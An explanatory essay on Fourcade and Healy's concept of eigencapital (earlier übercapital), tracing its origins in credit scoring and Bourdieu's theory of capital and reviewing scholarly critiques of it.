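# Eigencapital in Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy's The Ordinal Society

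## Where did the idea of eigencapital come from?

Eigencapital is a sociological term for the advantage a person has from being well placed across many digital scores, records and ties, such as measures of financial reliability, online influence, healthy habits or productivity at work. Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who coined the word, count this advantage as a form of capital, a resource that people can build up and that brings them further benefits. Most readers meet it in their book *The Ordinal Society* (Harvard University Press, 2024). The idea is at least nine years older than the book, and for most of that time it was mainly called übercapital.

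Fourcade is professor of sociology at the University of California, Berkeley. She studied sociology and economics in Paris and took her doctorate at Harvard, according to the Goethe-Institut. Healy, professor of sociology at Duke University, studied at University College Cork and then at Princeton. *The Ordinal Society* argues that fifty years of change in how data are collected and analyzed have produced a society that runs on measurement and justifies itself by it. "Ordinal" refers to order, as in first, second and third. Healy told the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview that the title also refers to *ordinateur*, the French word for computer, which IBM's French branch adopted in the 1950s on the advice of a Latin professor and which once described a God who brings order to the world.

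Fourcade and Healy argue that people hand over data, often gladly, in return for free and useful services. Firms gather the data whether or not they yet know what to do with it. Software turns it into scores and matches, which determine what each person gets and on what terms. People who do well find the result convenient and tend to feel that it is also right, while those who do badly get harsher treatment that is likewise presented as deserved. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, in *Every Relevant Detail*, points out that most writing on digital technology is concerned with control, whereas Fourcade and Healy focus on hierarchy. She calls the third chapter the heart of the book. In that chapter they introduce eigencapital, which they build from their own idea about credit scores and a much older one about capital.

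### Credit scores and classification situations

The sociologist Max Weber held that people belong to the same class when they share a specific cause of their life chances, and that this cause is ultimately their situation in a market. Later sociologists mostly took this to be the labour market. Fourcade and Healy (2013), in *Classification situations*, turned to consumer credit instead and added a point Weber had left out, that a person's place in a market may depend on a formal procedure a firm uses to sort its customers. They used the term "classification situation" for the resulting position in the credit market, which affects a person's life chances and brings a particular experience of debt. The standard case is a credit-risk band.

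The history behind this begins with American agencies that started collecting information on the reliability of merchants in the 1840s and of ordinary consumers in the 1870s, according to *Social order in the digital society* (2018), a report by the Berlin research institute HIIG on one of Fourcade's lectures. For a long time, a bank or shop officer still decided whether to lend after meeting the applicant, noting their appearance and conversation, and listening to local gossip. By the 1950s lenders were using past borrowers' records to make statistical predictions, though their files also recorded marriages, promotions and arrests. Under the practice known as redlining, lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, usually because of the residents' race, so some people never got as far as an interview.

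Congress outlawed redlining in housing in 1968. In 1974 it passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbade lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, religion, national origin, age and marital status. Credit scoring offered lenders a way to comply, because a score draws on a person's own history of borrowing and repaying and leaves out the forbidden categories. In the 1970s government bodies endorsed it as a neutral method that would make lending fairer.

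It did widen access. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of households with a transaction account rose from 56 to 75 per cent in the poorest fifth of the American population. But a lender who can grade risk finely can charge risky applicants more instead of turning them away. Fourcade and Healy separate boundary classifications, which let people in or keep them out, from within-market classifications, which place everyone admitted on a scale and attach a price to each step. They claim that American credit moved from relying on boundary classifications to relying on within-market ones. Payday lending shows what this could mean at the lower end. Payday lenders advance small sums against the next wage, but only to people who already have a bank account. They had about 2,000 shops in 1996 and 23,600 in 2007, and their loans typically carried annualised interest above 400 per cent. The old group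 differences did not vanish either. Fourcade and Healy cite Federal Reserve findings from 2007 that minorities were still more likely than white applicants to get no credit, or worse treatment, after allowing for other differences.

Insurers, landlords, employers and some people looking for a partner then began to consult credit scores outside the credit market. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this "off-label" use, after the medical practice of prescribing a drug for something other than its original purpose. Jürgenmeyer and Krenn (2016), in *Classification Situations*, relate his example of the loop that can result. Equifax, one of the three large credit bureaus, used employment data to produce credit scores, which employers then used to choose whom to hire. In 2015, New York City banned employers from hiring or promoting on the basis of credit histories, and advertised the law in the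 subway with the line "You are more than your credit score".

Fourcade and Healy found that some people at the very bottom have no score because they live outside mainstream credit, while others have scores so low that the scores only keep them out of it. They called these people the lumpenscoretariat, a play on lumpenproletariat, Marx's word for the destitute layer beneath the organised working class.

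The evidence for all this comes from the United States, which is an unusual case. When Fourcade and Healy wrote, it had about 5.2 credit cards per adult, against 0.17 in France, and many countries with stronger welfare states had no private credit bureaus. They acknowledge this, and treat American credit as the most developed instance of a general process. They may be right, but data on credit cannot establish that the same process occurs in schools or hospitals.

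The 2013 concept also leaves out what a person carries from the bank to the landlord and on to the insurer, because it describes only the category into which a firm puts them. But the article hints at this in discussing Weber, who thought that people come to a market with individual endowments. Fourcade and Healy remark that we would now think of these as various sorts of capital.

### Bourdieu's forms of capital

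Fourcade and Healy had in mind the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of capital. *The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) starts with roulette, where anyone can become rich at the next spin, regardless of the previous one. In society, by contrast, people accumulate things over time, and what they have accumulated makes some futures more likely for them than others. For Bourdieu, capital is accumulated labour that its holders can use in this way. Economists recognise only money and property as capital, and he thought that this hid most of what was going on.

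He distinguished several forms of capital. Economic capital is money, or anything that turns directly into money, such as a house. Cultural capital is the knowledge, taste and skill that a society values, such as the ease with which a doctor's daughter talks to her teachers. Social capital consists of connections and the obligations that go with them, like an uncle who can arrange a first job. Capital becomes symbolic when people no longer see it as capital and take it for competence or rightful authority. For example, visitors to a private gallery admire the owner's eye and forget the fortune that paid for the pictures.

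Cultural capital exists in three states. In the embodied state it is part of a person, like the ability to play the piano. Bourdieu compares acquiring it to getting a suntan, which nobody can do for someone else. In the objectified state it is a thing, such as the piano itself. Parents can leave their children the piano but not the ability to play it. In the institutionalised state it is a credential, such as a music diploma, which certifies its holder's competence whether or not they have practised lately. Bourdieu notes that in a competitive examination the last candidate to pass and the first to fail have nearly the same mark, yet go on to different lives. A lender draws the same kind of line when it divides a continuous range of credit scores into prime and subprime.

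Embodied capital is closely tied to what Bourdieu calls habitus, the lasting dispositions that a social position instils. An accent is one sign of habitus, and Fourcade and Healy give where people shop as another. A working-class American is free to enter Bloomingdale's, a department store for richer customers, but she is more likely to walk into a Walmart because it feels like the place for her. The clerk she deals with there is also more likely to resemble her.

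Finally, one form of capital can turn into another, at a cost and under certain conditions, a process Bourdieu calls conversion. Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, gives the familiar example of the newly rich who send their children to elite schools. Their money buys the child years free from earning a living, but the child still has to do the work of becoming cultivated. Because people must acquire cultural capital themselves, Bourdieu doubted that anyone could measure it well, and he thought the time spent acquiring it was the least inexact measure.

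### From übercapital to eigencapital

On 17 June 2015 Humboldt University in Berlin hosted a conference whose title, "Classification Situations in Markets", came from the 2013 article. In her keynote, "Seeing Like a Market", Fourcade proposed adding übercapital to Bourdieu's forms of capital. This is the earliest dated use of the term on record. It may not have been the first, since she and Healy also presented versions of the work at Yale, Boston College, several University of California campuses and the meetings of the American Sociological Association.

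In Jürgenmeyer and Krenn's report of the keynote, übercapital comes from a person's position and trajectory in ratings and gradings of all kinds, and it counts across different areas of social life. Fourcade argued that if access to resources depends on it, people have to behave as the classifiers want, by leaving digital traces, going into debt and repaying it, and showing that they understand money. Healy, speaking at the same event, said that racial differences in missed payments and similar credit troubles persist at every level of income, but that scores hide this by presenting them as individual choices. Jürgenmeyer and Krenn were sympathetic, though they already wanted to know how übercapital related to the forms of capital that Bourdieu had described.

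The keynote became an article of the same name, which appeared online in December 2016 and in print the next year. In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) first define übercapital as "any form of capital arising from one's digital records". A few pages later they tie it to a person's standing under scoring, grading and ranking methods. The two definitions differ slightly, because a record of a purchase is not yet a score. A third definition combines them by describing übercapital as all the digital information available about an individual, "ordered and made tractable through scoring and ranking methods". On this account, people gain or lose by their digital records once somebody has put those records in order.

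Fourcade and Healy explain the prefix *über* in two ways. It is German for "over" or "above", and the new capital stands above the others in that it generalises them. This capital derives partly from a person's existing money, culture and connections, and is partly independent of them. The prefix also recalls Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, the extraordinary individual who towers over everybody else, which suits a capital that people read as a mark of superiority. For example, a landlord may take a good credit report as proof of a trustworthy character. In a footnote, they also joke about Uber, the taxi firm, which rates its customers as well as its drivers.

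The article also distinguishes übercapital from the earlier concept of a classification situation. Übercapital measures a resource or a performance, whereas a classification situation reflects what a firm can earn from someone. The two can differ sharply. For example, companies pay well for lists of people with gambling problems.

Fourcade and Healy used both "übercapital" and "eigencapital" in their 2017 article. The introduction gives the two names side by side, and the section on übercapital calls "eigencapital" an equally apt name because analysts so often reduce the relevant data by computing eigenvalues and eigenvectors. In 2024, *The Ordinal Society* made eigencapital the main name. A common account has Fourcade and Healy inventing übercapital first and renaming it for the book. *A digital market for a new society* (Díaz Triñanes 2024), for instance, describes eigencapital as something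 they "previously developed as übercapital". This is fair as a description of which name was more prominent at each time, but it omits that both were in print from the start.

The authors were careful in 2017 about how much of this existed. Übercapital, they wrote, was present "mainly in potentia", and for it to become real three developments would have to fuse into one system of measurement. They had introduced each with a recent case:

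- the reach of the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013;
- the unifying role of the credit score, which many unconnected institutions already consulted;
- the technical capacity of a Facebook or a Google to act on individuals, as Facebook had done when it tested whether it could spread moods among its users.

Finance had gone furthest, since specialised firms were already combining unusual sources of data to judge customers with little credit history. Elsewhere Fourcade and Healy saw only "fragments, shreds and patches of a possible future", along with absurd product recommendations and terrible dates. Still, they advised sociologists not to assume that the engineers would fail.

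Fourcade was still using the older name, übercapital, when she lectured in Berlin again on 7 May 2018, with *The Ordinal Society* already announced as forthcoming. HIIG's account of the lecture explains the term first of all as an ironic allusion to Uber, a joke that had previously been in a footnote. It also takes the prefix to mean that the evaluation hangs over people who can neither see nor control it, and determines their access to goods and services.

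The book, published six years after the article, uses the name eigencapital but keeps much of the substance. Sauder (2025), in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy. The Ordinal Society*, describes a resource that eases access and improves service while remaining opaque to the person who holds it. All of that was in the article, as was the idea that it covers the whole of someone's digital dealings. The lumpenscoretariat and the jokes about sociologists who find a new capital wherever they look also reappear. The book retains the article's sense of something unfinished, and Díaz Triñanes reads it as a description of changes that have not yet fully crystallised.

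The changes are mostly in emphasis. The new prefix drops the allusions to the *Übermensch* and the taxi firm, and draws attention to how a system condenses many measurements into a profile, whereas "über" emphasised who stands above whom. Fourcade and Healy also broadened the underlying concept of a classification situation. In 2013 it was a position in the credit market. By 2024 it was a position in "a general system of categories", as Bonnamy quotes them in *Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*. They now define eigencapital as a summary of where a person stands across many such situations, which joins two concepts that the 2017 article had carefully kept separate. The book also applies Bourdieu's three states of capital (embodied, objectified and institutionalised) to eigencapital. The 2017 article drew on Bourdieu throughout but did not divide übercapital in this way.

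## What is eigencapital and how does it work?

In *The Ordinal Society*, Fourcade and Healy define eigencapital as "a vector of information that summarizes your situation and value across many features". The full definition, which Sauder quotes, adds that the vector compactly represents a person's position among many classification situations. A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order. Suppose a woman's list has four entries, which measure how reliably she repays loans, how carefully she drives, how many people follow her online and how productive she is at work. Each number gives her position on one scale, and together they locate her in a four-dimensional space, much as latitude and longitude locate a town on a map. A realistic list would have far more entries, including some for the value of her social network.

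Eigencapital is the advantage a person gets from being well placed in the records kept about her. The book has a separate term, "data double", for the likeness of her that someone could put together from those records. Healy credits that phrase to the historian Dan Bouk.

Nobody computes a person's eigencapital. Fourcade and Healy acknowledge in the book that the data are "not all gathered into a single place", and Viljoen concludes that eigencapital is more a theoretical concept than a reality. There are many separate scores instead, often made to order for one company and on scales that do not match. In their reply to Chorev and two other reviewers, Fourcade and Healy describe a credit score as part of a person's eigencapital but a poor representation of it, just as a single diploma is a poor representation of cultural capital. In practice, an observer can judge a person's eigencapital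 only by its effects, such as how easily the person gets a loan, a flat or a job.

### From trace to treatment

The process begins when a machine records something a person does. Amazon, for example, can tell from its Kindle e-readers how far people get in a book. Fourcade and Healy cite an estimate that readers of Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* read 2.4 per cent of it on average.

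Such a record affects someone's standing only if an organisation can link it to her. In the United States the Social Security number made this much easier. The government introduced it in the 1930s to track the earnings of workers in the Social Security programme. The tax authorities adopted it in the early 1960s, and from 1970 the law required banks to collect it from their customers. Online, organisations can also link records to a person through an email address, a phone number or a credit card.

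Firms then match records from different sources. Data brokers combine their clients' files with public records such as court filings, voter information, property records and city fines, and sell the resulting lists and profiles. Fourcade and Healy use the term "data imperative" for the pressure to collect data, with or without a use in mind. They think firms obey it partly as a ritual, because a modern organisation is supposed to have data.

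Next, analysts turn the merged records into scores and categories. The data can be far removed from what they want to predict. The sociologist Threadgold (2025), in *Bourdieu in a Digitalised and Financialised World*, mentions a start-up, Creditvidya, that has used music-streaming data when approving loans. Another, Lenddo, uses concert-ticket data when deciding which students may borrow money for textbooks.

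Finally, an organisation acts on the result by admitting or rejecting the person, setting her a price, or treating her with more or less suspicion. States do this too. Fourcade and Healy list border control alongside credit checks and hiring platforms, and imagine an algorithm that labels someone an undesirable immigrant after sifting through their social media. In spring 2025, eight leading American colleges announced that they would look for evidence of civility in applicants' portfolios from an online tutoring platform, where students score one another's conduct in debates on controversial subjects. Whatever the person does after the decision leaves new traces, which can go into the next score.

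Fourcade once encountered such a system when it declined her credit card at a petrol station in a poor neighbourhood of Oakland. The clerk, angry but resigned, blamed the station's location. A few minutes later the card worked in Berkeley. Fourcade and Healy infer that a card company has something like a theory of taste, and a model that places each customer within it. This is only an anecdote, and the clerk was guessing at the cause, but it shows how a classification can affect someone who does not know it exists.

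In some markets the process is far from complete. Healy told Carroll that a car's record of how someone drives could help set that person's insurance price. But the sociologist Greta Krippner, a reviewer in the symposium, points out that insurers still set prices largely by group characteristics such as age, gender and marital status.

### What does "eigen" mean?

*Eigen* is German for "own" or "characteristic", and mathematicians use it for certain vectors that belong to a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the proportions between the vector's entries. An eigenvector keeps its proportions because the matrix multiplies every entry by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Analysts use eigenvectors to score positions in a network and to condense many measurements into a few. The two small examples below are illustrations, not Fourcade and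 Healy's calculations.

In a group of five people, A knows B, C and D, B and C know each other, and D knows E. We want to score them so that knowing well-connected people counts for more than knowing isolated ones. We start by giving everyone a score of 1. Then we replace each person's score with the sum of their contacts' scores, and divide all five results by the largest, so that the top score is 1 again. After one round, B and D both have 0.67, because each knows two people. After another round, B has 0.83 and D still has 0.67, because B's other contact besides A is C, who knows more people than E, D's other contact. If we keep repeating these steps, the scores settle as follows.

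| Person | Knows | Number of contacts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 1.00 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 0.82 |
| C | A, B | 2 | 0.82 |
| D | A, E | 2 | 0.57 |
| E | D | 1 | 0.26 |

From then on, adding up the contacts' scores multiplies everyone's score by the same number, about 2.214. This number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who knows whom, and the five final scores form the corresponding eigenvector. Sociologists call this measure eigenvector centrality. A person's score can change even if she does nothing. For instance, if E got to know B and C, D's score would rise from 0.57 to 0.65.

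Google's PageRank applies a similar method to web pages, giving more weight to links from pages that themselves rank highly. Fourcade and Healy take from PageRank the idea that status is "the high regard of highly regarded others", as Viljoen quotes them.

The other example combines two scores, one for repaying loans and one for careful driving. Suppose we standardise both, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) above it, and their correlation is 0.6. People who repay reliably tend to drive carefully too. The matrix of correlations has two eigenvectors. The first is the direction in which both scores rise together, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The second is the direction in which one score rises as the other falls, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The eigenvalues measure how much people vary in each direction. An analyst who wanted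 a single number would keep the first direction, which captures 1.6 of the total of 2, or 80 per cent of the variation.

Suppose Ana scores 1 on both measures, and Ben scores 2 for repayment and 0 for driving. In the "both together" direction, we add each person's scores and divide by the square root of 2. This gives 1.41 for both Ana and Ben, so they are equal on that single number. In the other direction, we subtract the driving score from the repayment score before dividing, which gives 0 for Ana and 1.41 for Ben. A car insurer would want to know about that difference, since Ben is only an average driver. This is a good reason for Fourcade and Healy to define eigencapital as a vector, because a single number would lose that information.

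The prefix "eigen" is better understood loosely, as a name for the general practice of condensing many measurements into a position, because a lender can train a model to predict missed payments without computing any eigenvalues or eigenvectors.

### Life with and without eigencapital

Sauder mentions that people with plenty of eigencapital board aeroplanes and cross borders more easily, and get premium memberships and special benefits. Fourcade and Healy add better prices and kinder treatment, but they are most interested in trust. People who pay in cash and deal mainly with those they know have little reputation beyond their own community, whereas a shopper with a good record carries her reputation with her, and strangers accept it. Fourcade and Healy compare this to the privilege of a gentleman abroad, whom people trusted on the strength of his word and a letter of introduction, though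 the modern version is at least nominally open to everyone.

She may not notice the advantage. When a bank's software stops a thief from using her card, she never sees the thief, and no sales clerk questions her honesty. The political scientist Henry Farrell, a friend of Fourcade and Healy, calls eigencapital "the distributed favor of the algorithms" in his newsletter Programmable Mutter. He thinks life may be even more pleasant for those who do not realise that anything is making it easier.

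At the other end is the lumpenscoretariat, the people with very low scores or none. In 2017 Fourcade and Healy added that these people live mainly on cash and have too little to interest even predatory lenders. Threadgold also includes those whose data are "non-compliant". Someone with no record may be unable to borrow at all because a lender has nothing to calculate with, so more data might help. Someone with a bad record may get a loan on terrible terms, and more data could make their situation worse.

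Fourcade and Healy also claim that in a system of classification situations nobody is in principle outside the market, since a firm can serve anyone on profitable terms. This seems to contradict the idea of a lumpenscoretariat, but they limit the claim to people the firm can see. They note that people who are invisible to lenders can still be monitored. The poorest people are often the targets of the most harmful data collection, and those who rely on public benefits are especially exposed to intrusive state surveillance. Public provision could divide people even before it became digital. Fourcade (2021) argues in *Ordinal citizenship* that the social rights of the twentieth century softened economic inequality but also separated citizens by how much they could achieve through them.

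Someone with a good position can lose some of its benefits by trying to leave no record. In *Internet Privacy and What Happens When You Try to Opt Out*, Princeton sociologist Vertesi (2014) describes trying to hide her pregnancy from the internet and marketing companies. She stayed off social media, kept friends and relatives from mentioning the pregnancy on Facebook, avoided buying baby things by credit card, and browsed with Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website. To buy a stroller from Amazon, her husband took $500 in cash to a pharmacy for gift cards. According to Salon (2014), a notice there warned that the shop had to report excessive transactions to the authorities. Vertesi concluded that opting out "can appear criminal" (quoted in The Dish, *The Myth Of Opting Out*, 2014).

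Fourcade and Healy say that a middle-class couple who spend cash in this way look like members of the lumpenscoretariat. They describe the suspicion as an automated inference, but here it came from a notice on the wall that applied to every customer, whatever their score. The episode is therefore better evidence that institutions distrust payments they cannot trace than that an algorithm had rated the couple poorly.

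### Why do scores feel deserved?

A credit score seems to record only what a person has done. People usually see actions as choices, and choices as signs of character. Fourcade and Healy argue that the score therefore comes to look like a moral judgment. If one borrower misses a payment through bad luck and another's parent pays the bill for him, the scoring system counts the first case as a poor decision and the second as a wise one.

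Healy gave Carroll the example of counting steps. Someone asked how far he walked today may guess badly or exaggerate, but his watch has a record. This apparent accuracy gives classifications based on behaviour much of their authority, and makes a good or bad position seem earned. People also learn from scores that they should spend, but in a controlled way, and drive, but not too fast. Many feel nervous when a car dealer runs a credit check.

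According to Viljoen, Fourcade and Healy say in the book that good behaviour in any market is whatever makes for a profitable sale. A customer can therefore feel morally approved of when she is merely profitable to the seller.

The argument is plausible, but it concerns how people feel, and Fourcade and Healy offer little direct evidence about that. In 2017 they listed how people experience sorting among the questions that still needed research. Some people with low rankings also seem not to accept them. Viljoen notes that users whose posts get little attention may accuse a platform of "shadowbanning", or secretly limiting how many people see their posts. These users think the system has cheated them, not that they deserve their position, though they may still believe a fair ranking is possible.

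### Whose value?

Fourcade and Healy kept übercapital separate from classification situations in 2017 because a person can be worth a lot to a company without having much capital of their own. People on marketers' lists of problem gamblers, or of those with chronic diseases that require medication, are valuable because someone expects to make money from them. Being on such a list doesn't improve their standing with a bank or a landlord.

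Vertesi's pregnancy is a milder case. According to an interview with Vertesi reposted in KHM's *Can you hide from Big Data?*, marketers value data about an expectant mother 15 times as highly as data about an average person. The pregnancy made her more interesting to advertisers, though no more trustworthy, because expectant parents are about to buy many things for the first time.

Companies also profit from data in ways that have little to do with anyone's position. In Viljoen's example, if Tesla sets a driver's insurance rate from her driving record, her eigencapital matters because a better record could lower her rate. If Tesla pools many drivers' records to train self-driving software, the data is valuable in aggregate, and any one driver's rank makes little difference. Viljoen finds eigencapital useful for describing what individuals have, but marginal to this kind of profit.

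The 2024 definition of eigencapital may not preserve the distinction between a person's capital and their value to a firm. It makes eigencapital a summary of where someone stands across classification situations, which in 2017 reflected what a firm could extract from that person. For example, a man who repays his loans late and gambles heavily has little übercapital in the 2017 account but is valuable to a betting company. Under the 2024 definition, his late payments and his gambling are both entries in the same vector, which is supposed to summarise his "situation and value", but the definition does not specify to whom he is valuable.

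One way to keep the distinction is to judge every entry by its effect on the man himself. The book defines classification situations by their consequences for a person's life chances, and being on a list of problem gamblers harms his, however much a casino would pay for it. On this reading, the gambling lowers his eigencapital. But if good behaviour in a market is whatever makes a sale profitable, he behaves very well in the casino's market. Fourcade and Healy also wrote in 2025 that the economic value of a score depends entirely on who is using it and for what purpose. The new definition is compatible with the old distinction but does not make it, and without that distinction, a man who is easy to exploit could be counted as having high eigencapital if his file were detailed enough.

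## Is eigencapital a form of capital in Bourdieu's sense?

In 2017 Fourcade and Healy concluded that sociology needed another kind of capital, though they called the metaphor "a little threadbare" because their colleagues had already found capital in everything from good books to good looks. Their reasons for adding one follow Bourdieu fairly closely.

Eigencapital builds up over time, as Bourdieu's capital does. People add to it through years of recorded actions, in shops, pharmacies and courthouses as well as on social media. It brings advantages in more than one market. People have also begun to invest in it, for example by attending credit seminars or joining lending circles, whose members lend to one another in a way designed to raise their credit scores.

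Eigencapital derives partly from the older forms of capital, since people with high scores tend to be doing well in the economy anyway. But it is partly independent of them, since a member of a lending circle can raise her score without earning any more. Díaz Triñanes likewise thinks eigencapital inherits old inequalities but can still change society in ways of its own.

The relationship is different for each of Bourdieu's forms. The comparisons below are illustrations of it.

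| Bourdieu's form | How it can add to eigencapital | How eigencapital differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Money makes it easier to repay loans on time. | People can spend money or give it away, but they can do neither with a good record. |
| Cultural | Tastes and habits leave traces in purchases and messages. | Teachers and employers notice cultural capital when they meet someone, while software infers it from traces. |
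| Social | Well-placed contacts can raise a person's score in a network. | A friend may owe a favour, but a follower usually owes nothing. |
| Symbolic | A good reputation attracts followers, reviews and citations. | Symbolic capital needs other people's recognition, whereas software can favour someone nobody has noticed. |

*The Ordinal Society* also gives eigencapital Bourdieu's three states. Chorev (2025), in *The digitalizing process*, her contribution to the symposium, identifies the embodied state with habitus and observes that the book concentrates on a habitus that projects trustworthiness. The sociologist Elena Belyavskaya (2026), in *Табель о рангах в цифровую эпоху* ("A Table of Ranks for the Digital Age"), describes a good example from the book, a system patented by the rental company Airbnb for scoring how trustworthy its users are. She writes that the system draws on users'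 social media posts and the style of their messages, and can count mentions of alcohol or "negative" personality traits against them. Someone who grew up learning to write politely and not to mention her drinking would score well without trying.

A well-placed shopper's bank card can serve as an example of the objectified state, because she carries her reputation in it. The institutionalised state would include labels such as "prime borrower" or "Platinum member", which organisations use to certify someone's standing.

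These two parallels are loose, because eigencapital is harder to pass on than a piano and easier to lose than a diploma. A woman can leave her piano to her children, who may learn to play it, but her bank card is no use to them. At most, she can keep their own records clean by paying their bills while she is alive. A diploma lasts for life, whereas a borrower can lose her prime status after a few missed payments.

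Fourcade and Healy think eigencapital differs from the forms of capital Bourdieu described mainly because it is numerical from the start. Bourdieu believed that cultural and symbolic capital can be seen mainly in their effects, such as the money, power or authority they help people obtain, so sociologists had to work out their value from outside. Scores and follower counts, by contrast, are produced within the setting where people use them. The difference is one of degree, because schools have long given marks, and teachers and employers have long acted on them. But nobody marked a person's table manners or circle of friends, and companies now have data on such things.

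### A new form, or old capital in digital form?

Jürgenmeyer and Krenn, reporting on the 2015 conference, wondered whether übercapital was a new form of capital at all. One of their examples is the h-index, which Google Scholar displays on researchers' profiles. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. Such figures increasingly influence academic careers, but Jürgenmeyer and Krenn consider them essentially digital versions of the capital that already counted in science, namely recognition from colleagues.

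They therefore suggested that "digital" might be a fourth state of capital, alongside embodied, objectified and institutionalised. A scientist's capital could then exist as skill in the laboratory, as equipment, as a doctorate or as an h-index. Fourcade had compared übercapital to a gentleman's letter of introduction, which attests to his reputation, so they also suggested that übercapital might simply be symbolic capital in a digital state.

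In *Status Work in the Data Society*, the sociologist Steffen Mau (2018) takes much the same view. He describes MyLife, an American website that gives adults a reputation score from 0 to 5, based on government records, social media and reviews by other people. Parents can use it to check a babysitter by typing in her name and zip code. A babysitter with a good score gets more work, so her reputation turns into money. Mau calls such scores symbolic capital expressed in numbers. He grants that the numbers make a difference, because a good name used to be known only locally or in one line of work, but parents can now compare two strangers with a click.

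The idea of a digital state of capital works well for the h-index, which covers one activity in one field. It works less well for a MyLife score, which mixes criminal records, social media and other people's opinions, and so isn't a digital version of just cultural or just social capital. Symbolic capital fits better, since a landlord who trusts an applicant because of a good credit report is mistaking capital for merit.

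However, some of the advantages of eigencapital require no such belief. A bank's software lets a payment through because the purchase fits a pattern in the data. The people who designed the software may have had a respectable customer in mind, but nobody needs to have formed a good opinion of this particular customer for her to benefit. This is the best reason to regard eigencapital as more than symbolic capital in digital form.

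Eigencapital's partial independence from money and education is a weaker reason to call it a separate form of capital. A diploma is also partly independent of what its holder still knows, but Bourdieu counted it as a state of cultural capital rather than a separate form.

Jürgenmeyer and Krenn also asked whether übercapital absorbs economic capital, which Bourdieu thought lay at the root of all other forms of capital. The 2017 article claims only that people who do well in one tend to do well in the other. They also asked what übercapital does outside the economy, for example in politics or science. It is hard to see how a high credit score would help a physicist win an argument about physics. If each field has its own metrics and people in it ignore those of other fields, then "digital state" describes übercapital better than "new form".

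### Can people convert it?

Chorev argues that Fourcade and Healy replace Bourdieu's conversion with aggregation, which adds many scores up into one. She thinks this makes some of the most interesting questions harder to ask, such as how much money a given online standing is worth, or what the online equivalent is of sending a child to an elite school or buying an expensive work of art.

Chorev's main example is influencers, whom the book mentions only once. She wants to know what offline capital, if any, helps someone go viral, and when popularity online turns into money. She is especially interested in cases where something of no value offline becomes valuable online. For instance, a teenager whose knowledge of an obscure video game impressed nobody at school might attract a large audience by talking about it online.

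Chorev makes a similar point about habitus. The trustworthy habitus in the book largely mirrors people's existing class positions, but she thinks the digital world also creates new kinds of habitus, such as those of influencers and of Uber drivers, whom the company constantly monitors and ranks. It may even undo old ones. She mentions the viral video of a white woman who called the police on a Black birdwatcher, which she thinks made other entitled white women reflect on their behaviour and perhaps change it.

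In their reply, Fourcade and Healy deny that eigencapital has to be a single score. They agree that conversion matters, and argue that their concept makes conversion easier to study because online influence is already a number, so people can more readily turn it into money, which is also a number. They compare this to a move from shadow prices to exchange rates. A shadow price is an estimate of what something is worth when it has no market price, such as how much a refined accent adds to a lawyer's income. An exchange rate is the rate at which people actually trade. If an advertiser pays an influencer $500 for a post to 50,000 followers, the exchange rate is one cent per follower.

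This answers only part of Chorev's question. It explains why it might be easy to study how online influence is converted into money, but it gives no conversion rates and doesn't explain how offline capital turns into online influence. People also can't convert something just because it has a number. A woman who walks 12,000 steps a day has an exact count, but it is worth money only if an insurer or employer offers her something for it. She can't sell a high credit score, though it may get her a cheaper loan. Belyavskaya's review, published in May 2026, still lists conversion among the doubts about eigencapital.

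Dating apps are a good test, because users can pay to improve their chances. According to Belyavskaya, the book describes apps that rank people much as Google ranks web pages, giving more weight to interest from sought-after users. The rankings also depend on how often users log in and how many photographs they post. Viljoen points out that users can supplement a low ranking by paying for a subscription. She thinks this undermines the ranking, which is supposed to show how desirable people are, not how much they have paid.

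Money can evidently buy some of the advantages that eigencapital brings here, but that doesn't mean it has become eigencapital. A girl at an elite school keeps her education after her parents stop paying the fees. A man who pays a dating app to show his profile to more people, and drops back to his old position when he cancels, has only rented an advantage. But if some of the people who saw his profile were sought-after users, their interest might have raised his ranking. If he kept the higher position after cancelling, he would have converted money into eigencapital, and the subscription fee would be part of the price.

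A researcher with access to the company's data could find out which of these usually happens by comparing users' rankings before they subscribe and after they cancel. So Fourcade and Healy are right that digital records make it possible to study conversion. But somebody still has to do the research, and Chorev's questions suggest where to start, which a definition of eigencapital as a summary of someone's position doesn't.

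The owner of a platform has a more direct method. Viljoen recounts that Elon Musk reportedly had X's engineers change the algorithm to promote his posts, which he felt deserved more attention. Musk was rich enough to buy the company that set the rules, while most people can only try to score well under them.

### Is being measured the same as being capital?

Sociologists have long found symbolic capital hard to measure, and Bonnamy finds it ironic that the ordinal society now makes their work easier. Eigencapital consists of measurements by definition, so the organisations that rank people also produce ready-made measures of privilege, though she calls these partial and deeply problematic.

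Most sociologists may never see these scores. In their reply to the symposium, Fourcade and Healy note that the past decade has brought a great deal of rich but completely private data, which only a few lucky or well-connected researchers glimpse. Companies also rarely set out to measure privilege, so a sociologist who uses one of their scores as a measure of social advantage has to show that it measures advantage.

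Measuring something does not turn it into capital. Shoe size is easy to measure, but it does not help anyone get a cheaper loan. An uncle who can arrange a job is a form of capital for his nephew even if no researcher has mapped the family's contacts. Jackson's *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (2017) divides social capital into seven kinds, including information, favours and reputation, and discusses how researchers can identify most of them by measuring networks. They remain kinds of social capital once measured, so scoring a person's connections does not by itself create a new form of capital.

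More importantly, people act on the score. Jackson's measures help researchers understand a network, whereas a lender may change the interest rate because of a credit score. Two borrowers with the same income and habits can then get different terms if one has a longer record.

A score that affected only the decision for which a company designed it would be more like a ticket than like capital, which people can use in many situations. Eigencapital comes closest to Bourdieu's idea when a good record with a lender also helps someone with a landlord and an employer. Sauder observes that it does circulate among institutions in this way, and that organisations build it into further indexes. He adds that it becomes more abstract and more likely to misrepresent people as it moves away from its original context. For example, an employer who consults a credit score may take an unpaid hospital bill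 for a sign of carelessness.

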